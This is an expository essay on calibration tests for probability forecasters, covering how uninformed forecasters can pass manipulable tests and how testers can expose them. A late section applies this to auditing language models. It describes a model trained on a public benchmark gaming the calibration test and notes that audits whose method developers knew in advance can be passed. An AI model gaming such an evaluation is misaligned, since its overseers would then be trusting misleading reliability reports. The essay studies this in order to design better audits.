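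The usual way to build such a predictor is to find a group and a forecast value where the average error is too large, shift the forecasts there by that error, and repeat. Each shift reduces the average squared error over the population by at least the share of cases it affects times the square of the error corrected. If the method corrects only errors above 0.05 that affect at least 1 per cent of cases, each shift reduces the average squared error by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. The average squared error starts at 1 or less, so the method stops after at most 40,000 shifts. This calculation assumes the errors are known exactly. On real data, the checker needs enough cases in each group to estimate them.

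Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe calibration as a matter of distinguishing real outcomes from simulated ones, where each simulated outcome is drawn with the probability that the predictor stated. Outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, requires that no program on a given list can distinguish the two. Each program takes a case and its outcome as input and outputs yes or no. The predictor passes if every program outputs yes at almost the same rate for real and simulated outcomes.

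The requirement becomes stricter as the programs get more access to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues consider programs that receive none of its forecasts, programs that receive its forecast for the case at hand, programs that can query it on other cases, and programs that can read its code. The version with only the forecast at hand is closely related to multicalibration. Dwork and colleagues prove that the predictor may need much more computation to meet the stricter versions, and they argue on this basis that auditors should be able to query a risk-prediction program instead of receiving only its past forecasts.

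The guarantee is weak for small groups. Suppose a program returns yes if a case belongs to a certain group and the event happens. Its real and simulated rates of returning yes differ by the group's share of the population times the average error in that group. If the permitted difference is 0.01, the average error can be at most two percentage points in a group that makes up half the population, but it can be any size in a group that makes up 1 per cent.

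The list also limits what a pass can establish. If the list contained every group definable from the recorded features, the argument about *p* and *q* would apply again, and only the correct probability given those features would pass. But a practical list is much shorter. In Dwork and colleagues' example, the outcomes are already certain but no feasible computation can predict them, and giving everyone a probability of 0.5 passes every feasible test.

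### The forecaster's certainty about itself

Dawid's theorem holds for every distribution, including the distribution P from which a Bayesian forecaster derives its probabilities. If P is right, the forecasts are correct by definition and pass any checking rule fixed in advance. Dawid calls a forecaster coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability and it updates by conditioning. Such a forecaster therefore gives probability one to being calibrated.

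In Dawid's example, a forecaster states the median of its distribution for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, so it always gives an even chance that the temperature will be higher than the stated value. Suppose the temperature is higher on 80 of the first 100 days. According to the forecaster, these were independent events with probability one half, and the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. The forecaster must still treat the result as luck and give an even chance for the next day. If its distribution allowed it to learn from such a run, it would have been raising its medians during the 100 days.

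Dawid shows that the forecaster cannot coherently correct itself by saying 80 per cent where it would have said 50, because it had already seen the record when it arrived at 50 per cent and cannot give the same event two probabilities on the same information. He was troubled that a coherent forecaster must give probability zero to its own long-run miscalibration, which plainly might happen. This conflicts with a version of "Cromwell's rule" to which he was committed, which says that one should not give probability zero to anything that might really happen. He thought the problem was harmless for a constructed statistical system, because its users rely on it only tentatively and will change or discard it once its predictions conflict with the outcomes. He recommended treating one's own opinions the same way, although he conceded that this is incoherent and does not guarantee better forecasts.

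In a comment printed with the article, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem and disputed its importance. To write down P in full, a forecaster would have to anticipate every future observation and scientific discovery and decide now how to respond to each. Kadane also thought that coherence was too mild a requirement for its consequences to be alarming. His example was a person who is coherent despite being sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day.

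### Belot's objection

Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, argues that Bayesians are certain of success where failure is typical. He uses a very weak requirement, high-low calibration, which is met if the average error tends to zero both on the days when the forecast is at least 0.5 and on the days when it is below 0.5.

His proof uses a game in which two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding finite blocks of outcomes. Player 1 wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the whole sequence, and Player 2 wants the forecaster to be miscalibrated. On each turn, Player 2 keeps adding whichever outcome the forecaster thinks less likely, until the average error on either the high or the low forecasts is at least 0.25. Each of these outcomes produces an error of at least 0.5, so after a thousand well-calibrated days, Player 2 never needs more than another thousand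 to reach 0.25. Player 2 can do this on every turn, whatever Player 1 has added, so the two average errors never both converge to zero.

Topologists call a set meagre if Player 2 can always keep the sequence out of it. They treat meagre sets as negligible and whatever holds outside them as typical. In this sense, every forecaster fails on typical sequences. Belot adds that all forecasting programs fail on the same typical sequences, because there are only countably many programs. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013; "orgulity" is an old word for pride), he makes a similar argument about learning whether a hypothesis is true. He concludes that these convergence theorems count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because they make a kind of arrogance compulsory.

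### Replies to Belot

A set of sequences can have probability one and still be topologically negligible, because topological size doesn't depend on how improbable Player 2's blocks are. The forecaster gives each outcome in such a block a probability of at most one half, so a block of a thousand outcomes has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Player 2 also needs longer blocks as the record grows.

In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues object that Belot's topological conditions require extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. Suppose a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Another 49,000 heads in a row would bring the frequency of heads to 0.99, and about 4.9 million tails after that would bring it down to 0.01. Runs like these can always be added, so on topologically typical sequences the frequency of heads swings between almost 0 and almost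 1 forever. Someone who gave high probability to whatever is typical would have to expect this of every coin. Kadane and colleagues would rather judge modesty by whether people with rival opinions let new evidence settle their disputes, and they use Blackwell and Dubins' theorem to say when it can.

This is a good reason not to use topology to predict what will happen, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, by Nielsen and Stewart, defends a version in which rationality need only *permit* some doubt. But a Bayesian with countably additive probabilities isn't allowed to give even a one-in-a-million chance to its own long-run failure.

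Adam Elga replies by giving up countable additivity, and Nielsen and Stewart extend his reply. Pomatto and colleagues prove that, for any reasonable notion of a small set, some finitely additive opinion gives probability zero to every small event. If "small" means meagre, a forecaster with this opinion is certain that it will not be calibrated, since by Belot's theorem the sequences on which it is calibrated form a meagre set.

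One can attach such an opinion to any forecasting system by keeping the system's probability for every finite record and giving probability zero to every meagre set. These requirements never conflict, because the set of sequences that begin with a given record is never meagre. An ordinary Bayesian with the same forecasts is certain of success, and a mixture of the two opinions can have any degree of doubt in between. All these opinions assign the same probability to the next outcome after every possible record. Elga's approach therefore answers the charge that rationality forbids doubt, but the doubt it permits makes no difference to any forecast or to any bet settled by a known date.

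Simon Huttegger instead suggests using a large but finite number of observations, where the forecaster is no longer certain. By the inequality used above, it must give a probability of at most 5 per cent to an average error above 0.05 on 740 selected cases. This removes the dispute about infinite sequences, but the forecaster remains extremely confident. On 10,000 selected cases, it gives such an error a probability below 10⁻²¹, whether its model is good or hopeless.

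Whether failure is typical also depends on what the forecaster is trying to learn. According to *Pride and Probability* (2024), convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several natural classes of problem, but every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is atypical. Someone who believes a coin is fair and asks whether it will ever land heads can fail to learn the answer only if every toss lands tails. If they ask instead whether the frequency of heads tends to one half, they are sure from the start that it does, and they will be wrong on topologically typical sequences.

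### What the certainty is worth as evidence

Coherence alone makes a forecaster certain that it is calibrated, whether its probabilities are right or wrong. Kadane's forecaster, who believes it will rain on odd-numbered days, is as certain of this as the best weather service. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis, so this certainty gives a user no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another.

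A system's report that its probabilities may be wrong can be more useful than a report of confidence in them. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.9 to each of a hundred events but reports that the expected number to happen is 80. The individual probabilities imply 90, so the reports contradict each other, and a user who trusts the figure of 80 should lower the individual probabilities. If a system reports confidence because it did well on several thousand earlier cases, a checker can examine those cases directly, and the reported confidence adds no further evidence.

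## How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass, and when it cannot

A forecaster can pass every possible checking rule only if their probabilities approach the correct ones. But an actual checker runs only some tests, and a forecaster who knows those tests and nothing else can often pass them. Economists call such a forecaster a strategic expert, and they call a test manipulable if a strategic expert can pass it with high probability whatever the outcomes are.

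### A sequence that defeats any fixed rule

A forecaster who knows nothing cannot be sure of passing a calibration test if a fixed rule determines each forecast from past outcomes. Oakes and Dawid each published a proof of this in 1985. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, gives a sequence that defeats any such rule, in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5. Forecasts below one half are always too low and the others are always too high, so the errors within each group never cancel.

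The rule from Dawid's example, (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), starts at 1/2, so the first day is dry. The next forecast is 1/3, so it rains, which brings the forecast back to 1/2, and the third day is dry. Dry and rainy days alternate this way forever. It never rains on the days forecast at 1/2, and it always rains on the days forecast at 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and so on.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the checker measures calibration. It has rained on 500 of the 1,000 days, and nearly all the forecasts are close to 0.5. Their distance from calibration is tiny, because changing them by an average of 0.15 percentage points would make them perfectly calibrated. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, cite a forecaster with a fixed rule whose total distance from calibration over *T* forecasts is at most 2√*T* + 1 on every sequence. After 10,000 forecasts,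 that is an average of about two percentage points. A bluffer can therefore satisfy this measure without randomising.

### How randomising helps

The adversary who produces the Oakes–Dawid sequence has to know each forecast before choosing the outcome. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on every sequence if it draws each forecast at random and the adversary must choose the outcome without seeing the current draw. This holds even if the adversary knows the forecaster's method and all its past forecasts.

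The forecaster can divide the range from 0 to 1 into *m* equal intervals and always state the midpoint of one of them. Over the times it has stated each midpoint, the forecaster tracks any excess of events above the number the interval's upper end allows, or any shortfall below the number its lower end requires. If some interval has neither, the forecaster states its midpoint. Otherwise, the lowest interval must have an excess, because its lower end is 0, and the highest must have a shortfall, because its upper end is 1. So some interval with an excess *E* lies directly below one with a shortfall *D*. The forecaster states the lower interval's midpoint with probability *D*/(*D* + *E*) and the upper interval's midpoint otherwise.

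Suppose the two intervals meet at 0.5, with *E* = 3 and *D* = 1, so the forecaster picks the lower interval a quarter of the time. If the event happens, the excess rises to 3.5 if the forecaster picked the lower interval, and the shortfall falls to 0.5 if it picked the upper one. The expected change in the sum of the squared tallies is ¼(12.25 − 9) + ¾(0.25 − 1) = 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, the expected change is ¼(6.25 − 9) + ¾(2.25 − 1), which is also 0.25.

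In general, the expected sum of squares grows by at most 1 per forecast, whatever the adversary does. After *T* forecasts, the tallies therefore add up to at most √(*mT*) on average. Stating midpoints adds at most *T*/(2*m*) to the total error. With a million forecasts and 100 intervals, the average error is at most 1.5 percentage points on any sequence. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) traces this kind of argument to a 1999 proof by Foster and describes it as computationally efficient.

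The intervals must become narrower over time for the error to vanish. V'yugin considers a forecaster whose possible values always stay at least Δ apart. The adversary makes the outcome 0 if the forecaster is more likely than not to state a number above one half, and 1 otherwise. The average error then repeatedly returns to at least Δ/4, either on the forecasts above one half or on the rest. For a forecaster who states multiples of 10 per cent, that bound is 2.5 percentage points.

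Perchet (2018), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, notes that one can read Foster and Vohra's result as bad news or good news. It is bad news because an uninformed meteorologist can imitate an expert, and good news because anyone can make forecasts that match long-run frequencies without assumptions about the weather, though such forecasts need not be sharp.

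### The minimax argument

Sergiu Hart found a shorter proof in 1995 that does not require a forecasting rule. He writes it out in *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker", who decides whether it rains.

Suppose the game lasts *N*³ days and the forecaster may state only *N* evenly spaced values. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including how it randomizes, it could work out the probability of rain each day and state the nearest permitted value. Rounding would add at most 1/(2*N*) to the average error. Chance would add at most ½√(*N*/*N*³), which is also 1/(2*N*), so the expected error would be at most 1/*N*.

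Now suppose the forecaster must choose a strategy before learning the rainmaker's. In a game with finitely many strategies where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who may randomise loses nothing by committing first. This is John von Neumann's minimax theorem. The forecaster therefore has a single random strategy that keeps the expected error at or below 1/*N* against every rainmaker, including one who follows a fixed list of wet and dry days. A million days are enough to bring the expected error down to one percentage point.

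Hart remarks that the forecaster can obviously reply to a known strategy, but that the existence of a single forecasting strategy that works against all of them "comes as a big surprise". The proof doesn't specify this forecasting strategy. Foster and Hart point out that minimax proofs in this field establish that a procedure exists without constructing it. Even for 1,000 days, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lists of wet and dry days to consider.

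### How fast the error can fall

Theorists measure progress by the total calibration error, which is the expected calibration error, computed with a separate bin for every stated value, multiplied by the number of forecasts *T*. Both arguments above limit this total to a constant multiple of *T* to the power 2/3. For about two decades nobody improved on that exponent, and the best known lower bound was √*T*, the error that chance alone produces when the outcomes are fair coin flips.

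Qiao and Valiant raised the lower bound in 2021. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, raised it again and reduced the upper bound for the first time, though by an unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3. The last column of the table sets all unknown constants to one, so it shows only how the exponents compare.

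| Result | What it establishes | Exponent of *T* | Average error after a million forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra, 1998 | Some forecaster does at least this well | 0.6667 | 0.0100 |
| Dai and Fishelson, 2026 | Some forecaster does at least this well | 0.6629 | 0.0095 |
| Dagan and colleagues, 2024 | No forecaster can do better | 0.5439 | 0.0018 |
| Qiao and Valiant, 2021 | No forecaster can do better | 0.528 | 0.0015 |

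Dagan and colleagues prove their lower bound on calibration error using outcomes drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the forecasts. The bound therefore holds even for a forecaster who knows that distribution, so part of the error is not a sign of ignorance.

The recent bounds come from a game invented by Qiao and Valiant and played on a row of cells that stand for forecast values. A plus sign in a cell means that events forecast at that value have happened too often, and a minus sign means too rarely. In each round, one player points at an empty cell. The other may erase any plus signs to its right and any minus signs to its left, and must then put a sign in the chosen cell. An erasure represents reducing an existing error without adding to the calibration error. If events forecast at 0.4 have happened too often and the next event has a 30 per cent chance, the forecaster can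 state 0.4 and expect the excess to shrink. The fewer signs the second player can leave on the board, the smaller the calibration error that some forecaster can guarantee.

These improvements matter little in practice. Halving the average error takes 7.8 times as many forecasts with the new exponent, compared with 8 times as many with the old one. Zhang has turned the argument of Dagan and colleagues into an explicit program, but the program's running time grows like *T*^(7/2) times a logarithm, so a million forecasts would take on the order of 10²² steps.

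For smooth calibration error, the measure that treats nearby forecasts alike, Ji and Gu have settled the rate at √*T*. Fair coin flips don't prove this, because after a run of too many heads a forecaster can state slightly more than one half until the errors balance, which keeps the smooth error far below √*T*. Ji and Gu use an adversary that makes such corrections create errors of their own. Over 900 rounds, if the outcomes so far exceed the forecasts by a total of 4, the adversary gives the next event a probability of 0.5 + 4/40 = 0.6. To bring the total back down, the forecaster must then state more than 0.6. These forecasts are too high, and the smooth calibration error detects that. If the forecaster makes no correction and the total reaches 10, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end, so the total can never shrink.

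### Tests other than calibration

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that, if there is a deadline, no test can reliably distinguish a forecaster who knows nothing from one who knows the true probabilities. This includes tests stricter than calibration, such as one that checks how fast total error grows. When a calibrated system uses a fixed set of values, its total error from chance grows only like √*T*, while the error of a forecaster who knows nothing can grow faster. Ehud Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (2001) had already extended the calibration result to large collections of checking rules.

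Suppose a test of a single event rejects any stated probability above one half if the event doesn't happen, and any other stated probability if it does. A forecaster who states the correct probability has at least a 50% chance of passing. Any fixed number fails after one of the two outcomes, as in the Oakes–Dawid sequence. But a forecaster who knows nothing can state 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability and have a 50% chance of passing whatever happens, the same chance that the test guarantees to an honest expert.

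*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* gives a short proof of the general result. The proof uses a game in which an opponent chooses the data-generating process, the forecaster chooses a theory at random, and the forecaster's payoff is the probability of passing. A forecaster who knew the process could report it and pass with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the test's type I error. A version of the minimax theorem then implies that, for any δ above zero, the forecaster has a single way of randomizing over theories that passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ against every process. Some of these processes produce one particular sequence with certainty, and every sequence has such a process, so the guarantee holds on every sequence.

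Keeping the test secret doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the checker picks one of a thousand tests at random and tells nobody which. The same argument applies to the average over the thousand tests, so a forecaster who knows the list can still pass as often as an honest expert.

The proof uses the deadline to ensure that a small change in the process makes only a small change in the probability of passing. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result in 2008 to tests without a deadline, provided that any failure shows at some finite time. In the same year, Eran Shmaya extended it to tests that see the entire infinite record, provided that they use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. (The axiom of choice implies that there are exceptions to Shmaya's theorem, but they are sets too irregular for anyone to compute.)

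A forecaster can manipulate betting tests too. Suppose a sceptic buys a ticket that pays 1 for rain whenever the stated probability is below 0.5, and a ticket that pays 1 for no rain whenever it is higher. A forecaster who states 0.499 or 0.501 with equal probability gives the sceptic an expected gain of 0.001, whether or not it rains. By moving the two numbers closer together over time, the forecaster can keep this gain as small as it likes. V'yugin describes a theorem by Vovk and Shafer that covers any sceptic who announces the bets before the forecaster draws its number.

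### Two ways to catch a bluffer

A tester can do better by requiring the expert to hand over a complete theory before the first outcome. The tester then knows what the expert would have forecast after every possible record, including records that never occur. Dekel and Feinberg showed in 2006 that such tests can work. Pomatto and colleagues call them category tests.

In a simple version, the tester numbers all the finite records 1, 2, 3 and so on. For record *k*, the tester finds a continuation so improbable that the theory gives the record and its continuation together a probability below ε/2*ᵏ*. The tester rejects the theory if the data ever follow one of these continuations. The probabilities add up to less than ε, so an honest expert rarely fails. But every record has a continuation that leads to rejection. So if a bluffer randomises among five theories, the data can follow a continuation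 that rejects the first, then one that rejects the second, and so on, until all five have failed.

Olszewski and Sandroni later constructed a test with a similar property against every random strategy. The bluffer fails on all but a meagre set of sequences, which is negligible in the topological sense that Belot used. But the continuations on which the bluffer fails may be extremely improbable, and *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* acknowledges that such a topological result does not show how likely the test is to discredit anyone.

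Limits on computation can also stop a bluffer. The minimax theorem guarantees that a strategy for passing exists, but finding it may take too long. Fortnow and Vohra showed in 2009 that a checker can quickly run a test that no bluffer can be sure to pass without being able to solve hard computational problems.

Suppose the early outcomes spell out, in binary, the product of two large primes. The checker rejects the forecaster if the next outcomes spell out the smaller prime and the forecaster had given that string a probability below 5 per cent. A correct forecaster fails at most 5 per cent of the time, because the test rejects only when a string occurs that had a true probability below 5 per cent. The checker needs only to multiply and divide. But a bluffer who is certain to pass whatever the outcomes must give the smaller prime a probability of at least 5 per cent. Anyone could then factor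 the number in about twenty attempts by drawing strings from the bluffer's forecasts.

### Testing and merging

Pomatto and colleagues (2014) connect manipulating tests with Blackwell and Dubins' theorem. In their model, Alice, a tester, announces a test, and then Bob, a self-proclaimed expert, announces a complete opinion about the infinite future. The test specifies the finite records on which Alice will reject that opinion. It controls type I error if, under each permitted opinion, the probability that the test rejects that opinion is at most ε. Bob may choose at random among finitely many opinions. The test is nonmanipulable if, for each of Bob's random strategies, he is certain to fail after some finite record.

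Two theorems show when Bob, a forecaster who may know nothing, can be sure of a good chance of passing Alice's test. Both concern tests that control type I error, which means that they reject a correct opinion with probability at most ε. If Bob may announce any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms, including opinions that are only finitely additive, he can manipulate every such test and pass with probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes. If his opinion must also have the Blackwell–Dubins property, which means that it merges with every opinion compatible with it, Alice has a test that he cannot manipulate.

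For her test, Alice picks one infinite sequence in advance, say endless dry days. When Bob announces his opinion, she finds the shortest opening run of dry days that his opinion gives a probability below ε. She rejects him if the record begins with that run. The table shows the length of the run for several opinions when ε is 5 per cent.

| Bob's announced opinion | Dry days before rejection |
|---|---|
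| Rain has a probability of 0.5 every day | 5 |
| The probability of rain is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) | 20 |
| Rain has a probability of 0.1 every day | 29 |
| Rain has a probability of one in a million every day | about 3 million |

If Bob picks one of these four at random, he is certain to fail after three million dry days. He can't avoid this by choosing a different mixture, because each opinion in it has a finite limit, and the largest of those limits is still finite.

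An opinion that is only finitely additive may have no limit. Suppose Bob is sure that it will rain one day, but also sure that it won't rain by any given date. The usual laws of probability rule this out, because the probabilities of the first rain falling on each day would all be zero and yet have to add up to one, but Savage's axioms allow it. Bob gives every finite run of dry days a probability of 1, so Alice's test can never reject him.

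Such an opinion can also fail to merge, because no run of dry days can settle, for example, whether the first rain will come on an even-numbered or odd-numbered day. An opinion thus resists both testing and merging when it includes beliefs about the infinite future that no finite record affects.

The proof of manipulability uses opinions like Bob's. As before, an opponent chooses the process and Bob chooses a random announcement. The minimax theorem requires the opponent's options to form a compact set, which roughly means that limits of permitted choices are also permitted. Opinions that satisfy Savage's axioms don't form such a set, so Pomatto and colleagues let the opponent choose any finitely additive probability, including certainty that it will never rain. Bob can't report that certainty, because Savage's axioms don't allow a single infinite sequence to have positive probability. He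 can instead report that rain will come later than any named date. Pomatto and colleagues prove that Bob always has a substitute like this, which gives at least as much probability as the opponent's choice to every set of sequences on which Alice could reject at a finite time. If Bob reports the substitute, Alice's test rejects it with probability at most ε under the substitute, and therefore also under the opponent's choice.

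For the other theorem, they show that if an opinion has the Blackwell–Dubins property, all possible futures can be divided into finitely many groups, each defined by a finite record and each with a probability below ε under that opinion. Every infinite sequence therefore begins with a finite record improbable enough for Alice to use.

### How little the nonmanipulable test catches

Alice's test is nonmanipulable only in the sense that Bob can't be sure of passing. If it rains at least once in the first five days, he passes with any of the four opinions in the table. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, independently, and Bob claims the probability is 50 per cent. Alice rejects him only if the first five days are all dry, and the probability of that is 17 per cent. An ordinary calibration test on a few hundred days would be far more likely to reject him.

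Alice also can't set a common deadline. If she promised to finish within ten years, Bob could announce a probability of rain so small that the run that would fail him would take a century. Sandroni's theorem shows that no other test with a deadline would solve this problem.

The test uses only the probabilities that Bob gives to runs of dry days, but he must still announce everything in advance. Otherwise he could make up his forecasts as he went along, giving rain a probability of 1/10 on the first day, 1/100 on the second, 1/1,000 on the third and so on. The probability of endless dry days would then be about 0.89, so the probability of a dry run would never fall below 5 per cent, however long the run. Savage's axioms exclude such an opinion because it gives positive probability to a single infinite sequence, but Alice can't tell from any finite list of forecasts that Bob is forming such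 an opinion.

Pomatto and colleagues considered whether category tests could make the bluffer fail on more sequences. The obstacle is the kind of opinion raised in the replies to Belot. Such an opinion gives every small set probability zero, and it can also have the Blackwell–Dubins property. If Alice's test passed each opinion only on a small set of sequences, an honest expert with this kind of opinion would be certain to fail. So for any test that is fair to all such opinions, some bluffer is certain to pass on a set of sequences that isn't small. The stronger category tests require countable additivity.

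Pomatto and colleagues stress that merging matters here only because Bob may be lying. If he reports honestly, Alice can test any opinion, whether or not it would ever merge with another, by finding an event to which it gives low probability and seeing whether that event happens.

### Where learning and testing come apart

A bluffer that can learn to forecast like an expert is not always safe from testing, though the 2014 theorems might suggest otherwise. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives an example.

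A process is exchangeable if the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability. By de Finetti's theorem, any such process is equivalent to choosing a coin's bias at random from some prior distribution and then tossing that coin forever. The expert claims to know the prior. A bluffer who knows only that the process is exchangeable can start with a uniform prior, and its forecasts for the next toss will approach the expert's.

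But the early forecasts reveal the prior. A forecaster with the uniform prior who sees only heads states 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4. The running products of these forecasts are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which are the average values of the bias, its square and its cube under that prior. The full list of such averages determines the prior. Sandroni and Shmaya prove that the forecasts along any sequence contain the same information, so after an infinite record the tester knows both the forecaster's prior and the coin's actual bias. The tester can then reject if the bias falls in a set that has probability zero under that prior but is topologically large. An expert with the correct prior passes with probability one, while a bluffer fails with certainty for all but a topologically negligible set of processes.

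| Permitted processes | Record | Can a bluffer learn to forecast the next outcome? | Can a test of its actual forecasts expose a bluffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Infinite | No | No |
| Exchangeable | Infinite | Yes | Yes |
| Exchangeable | Finite | Approximately, if the record is long | No |

This doesn't contradict the 2014 paper, because the bluffer's forecasts merge with the process only weakly. As with the coin of bias 0.3, the uniform prior's probabilities for the long-run frequency never come to match those of the process, and the 2013 test uses this kind of mismatch.

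The last row of the table is the most relevant to practice. With a long enough finite record, one can estimate the coin's bias as accurately as one likes, but the minimax argument still applies, so the bluffer can still pass. The 2013 test never rejects anyone at a finite time, so nobody could run it, but it shows that being able to learn the expert's forecasts is different from being able to imitate them under test.

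### Which assumptions fit an AI audit

A language model is a complete theory in the sense of these theorems if its weights, its prompt format and the method of reading off its probabilities are all fixed. An auditor with a stored copy can find out what the model would have forecast after any record, including records that never occurred. A log of the model's answers contains only the forecasts it made, so Shmaya's theorem applies to any test that uses only the log. If the developer updates the model during the audit, or if the model searches a changing internet before it answers, the stored copy no longer gives the complete theory.

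Finite additivity is not a concern here because a program that gives a probability after every finite record defines a countably additive distribution. It therefore can't assign probabilities like Bob's to rain that comes later than any date.

Deadlines are a more serious difficulty, because every audit has one. The minimax argument requires only that the verdict depend on outcomes before the deadline, and it holds even if the auditor has read the whole theory. Access to the weights therefore doesn't by itself protect an audit whose method the developer knew in advance.

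A model trained to pass a known test resembles the strategic expert, even if no one intends to cheat. If training rewards a low expected calibration error on a public set of questions, it rewards anything that lowers that error, including vague forecasts near the base rate. The theorems show that some randomized strategy would pass on every sequence, but not that ordinary training finds one. Experiments are needed to determine whether current models misreport strategically.

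The theorems assume that the test is set before the forecaster chooses a strategy. An auditor can reverse this order by choosing the checking rules after the developer freezes the model but before anyone collects the outcomes. A correct forecaster still passes, since Dawid's theorem allows any rule fixed before the outcomes. A forecaster who knows nothing risks failing, and the risk is greater the less the developer could predict which rules the auditor would choose.

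The theorems also assume that the forecaster sees everything the test uses. If a developer claims that its model uses weather radar images, the auditor can use the same images to bet against the forecasts, and randomising will not protect a model that does not use them. Comparing the model with a rival forecaster can also reveal what a test of the model alone would miss.

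## Testing two forecasters against each other

A bluffer can pass a test that uses only its own forecasts and the outcomes, but it may fail if the tester also has the forecasts of someone better informed. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the chance of rain is 40 or 20 per cent, and only the informed forecaster sees the coin. The bluffer says 30 per cent every day. Given the weather record alone, 30 per cent is correct, so the bluffer passes every checking rule based on that record. But on the days when the informed forecaster says 40 per cent, it rains 40 per cent of the time, so the bluffer's forecast is clearly too low on those days.

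The minimax argument fails here for the same reason. In that argument, the bluffer forecasts with an average over the possible processes, which looks correct if the tester sees only the outcomes. A tester who also sees an informed rival's forecasts can tell where that average is wrong.

There is also a practical reason to compare forecasters. Someone who rejects a lone expert must still decide what to do, and may fall back on untested beliefs. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) argue in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* that for a person who has to act, the more natural question is often which of two forecasters to follow.

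### Cross-calibration

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends the ordinary calibration test to several forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance that unemployment will rise next month and another gives 30 per cent. The tester collects all the months with this pair of forecasts and calculates how often unemployment then rose. The frequency can't be both 40 and 30 per cent, so if the pair keeps recurring, at least one forecaster must fail the test.

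The formal test divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and the two forecasters name their intervals simultaneously so that a bluffer can't hear the rival's forecast and repeat it. A forecaster passes only if, for every pair of intervals that the two name together infinitely often, the frequency of the event on those occasions settles within the forecaster's own interval. Two forecasters who keep naming adjacent intervals can both pass if the frequency settles on the boundary, so the test may miss small disagreements.

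A forecaster who knows the true conditional probabilities passes with probability one, whatever the others do. The forecaster needs to know them only for the history that occurs. A bluffer can pass alongside this forecaster only if, from some point on, the two always state the same interval or adjacent ones. Feinberg and Stewart prove that for any bluffing strategy, including random ones, this happens with probability zero under all but a topologically negligible set of processes. A set that is negligible in this sense need not be improbable, which is also an issue in the dispute over Belot's theorem.

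The bluffer also fails with high probability within a finite time, but Feinberg and Stewart give no limit on that time that holds for all processes. In the coin example, by the fixed-sample formula, an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the bluffer's forecast of 30 per cent needs about 136 days on which the informed forecaster says 40 per cent, or about 272 days in all. With ten intervals for each of two forecasters, there are 100 possible pairs of intervals, and many may occur too rarely to test.

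The guarantee is much weaker if nobody is informed. A bluffer who knows the other forecasters' strategies can pass on every sequence, because once those strategies are fixed, the test is one of the manipulable single-forecaster tests that Lehrer studied. Feinberg and Stewart therefore consider a stricter version in which the intervals don't share their boundaries. In this version, if the bluffers randomise independently, no two of them can both pass, except on a negligible set of sequences. So usually at most one bluffer passes, but passing doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything.

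The stricter version can also reject an informed forecaster. Suppose the chance of rain is always slightly below 10 per cent but approaches it rapidly. The informed forecaster correctly names the interval below 10 per cent every day, but the frequency of rain converges to exactly 10 per cent, which belongs to the next interval. Bluffers who can coordinate their random choices can also act as one forecaster and all pass. Feinberg and Stewart leave open whether a tester could give them an incentive not to collude.

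### Comparing likelihoods

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a simpler comparison at about the same time. For each forecaster, the tester multiplies together the probabilities that the forecaster gave to what happened, and then prefers the forecaster with the larger product. If one forecaster always states the correct probability of 0.7 and the other always states 0.5, the tester has about a 98 per cent chance of preferring the first after 100 outcomes.

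According to Feinberg and Stewart, Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove a bound for their test that cross-calibration lacks. The test is unlikely to rank a bluffer above an informed forecaster unless the bluffer's probabilities are close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods that doesn't depend on the bluffer's strategy. But because the test always ranks forecasters relative to each other, two bluffers can manipulate it together.

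The test can also choose the wrong forecaster on very little evidence. Suppose the informed forecaster correctly gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on the first day, the rival gives 100 per cent, and they agree from then on. If it rains on the first day, the rival's product is larger by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and that ratio never changes. The test therefore has a 90 per cent chance of permanently choosing the wrong forecaster.

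*On Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) sets out conditions that would rule out such errors. The test can pick either forecaster as better or give no verdict, and it must treat the two alike. It must be "error-free", which means a forecaster with the correct probabilities is certain not to lose. It must also be "reasonable", which means that if one forecaster gives an event a positive probability and the other gives it zero, the first must have a positive probability of winning when the event happens.

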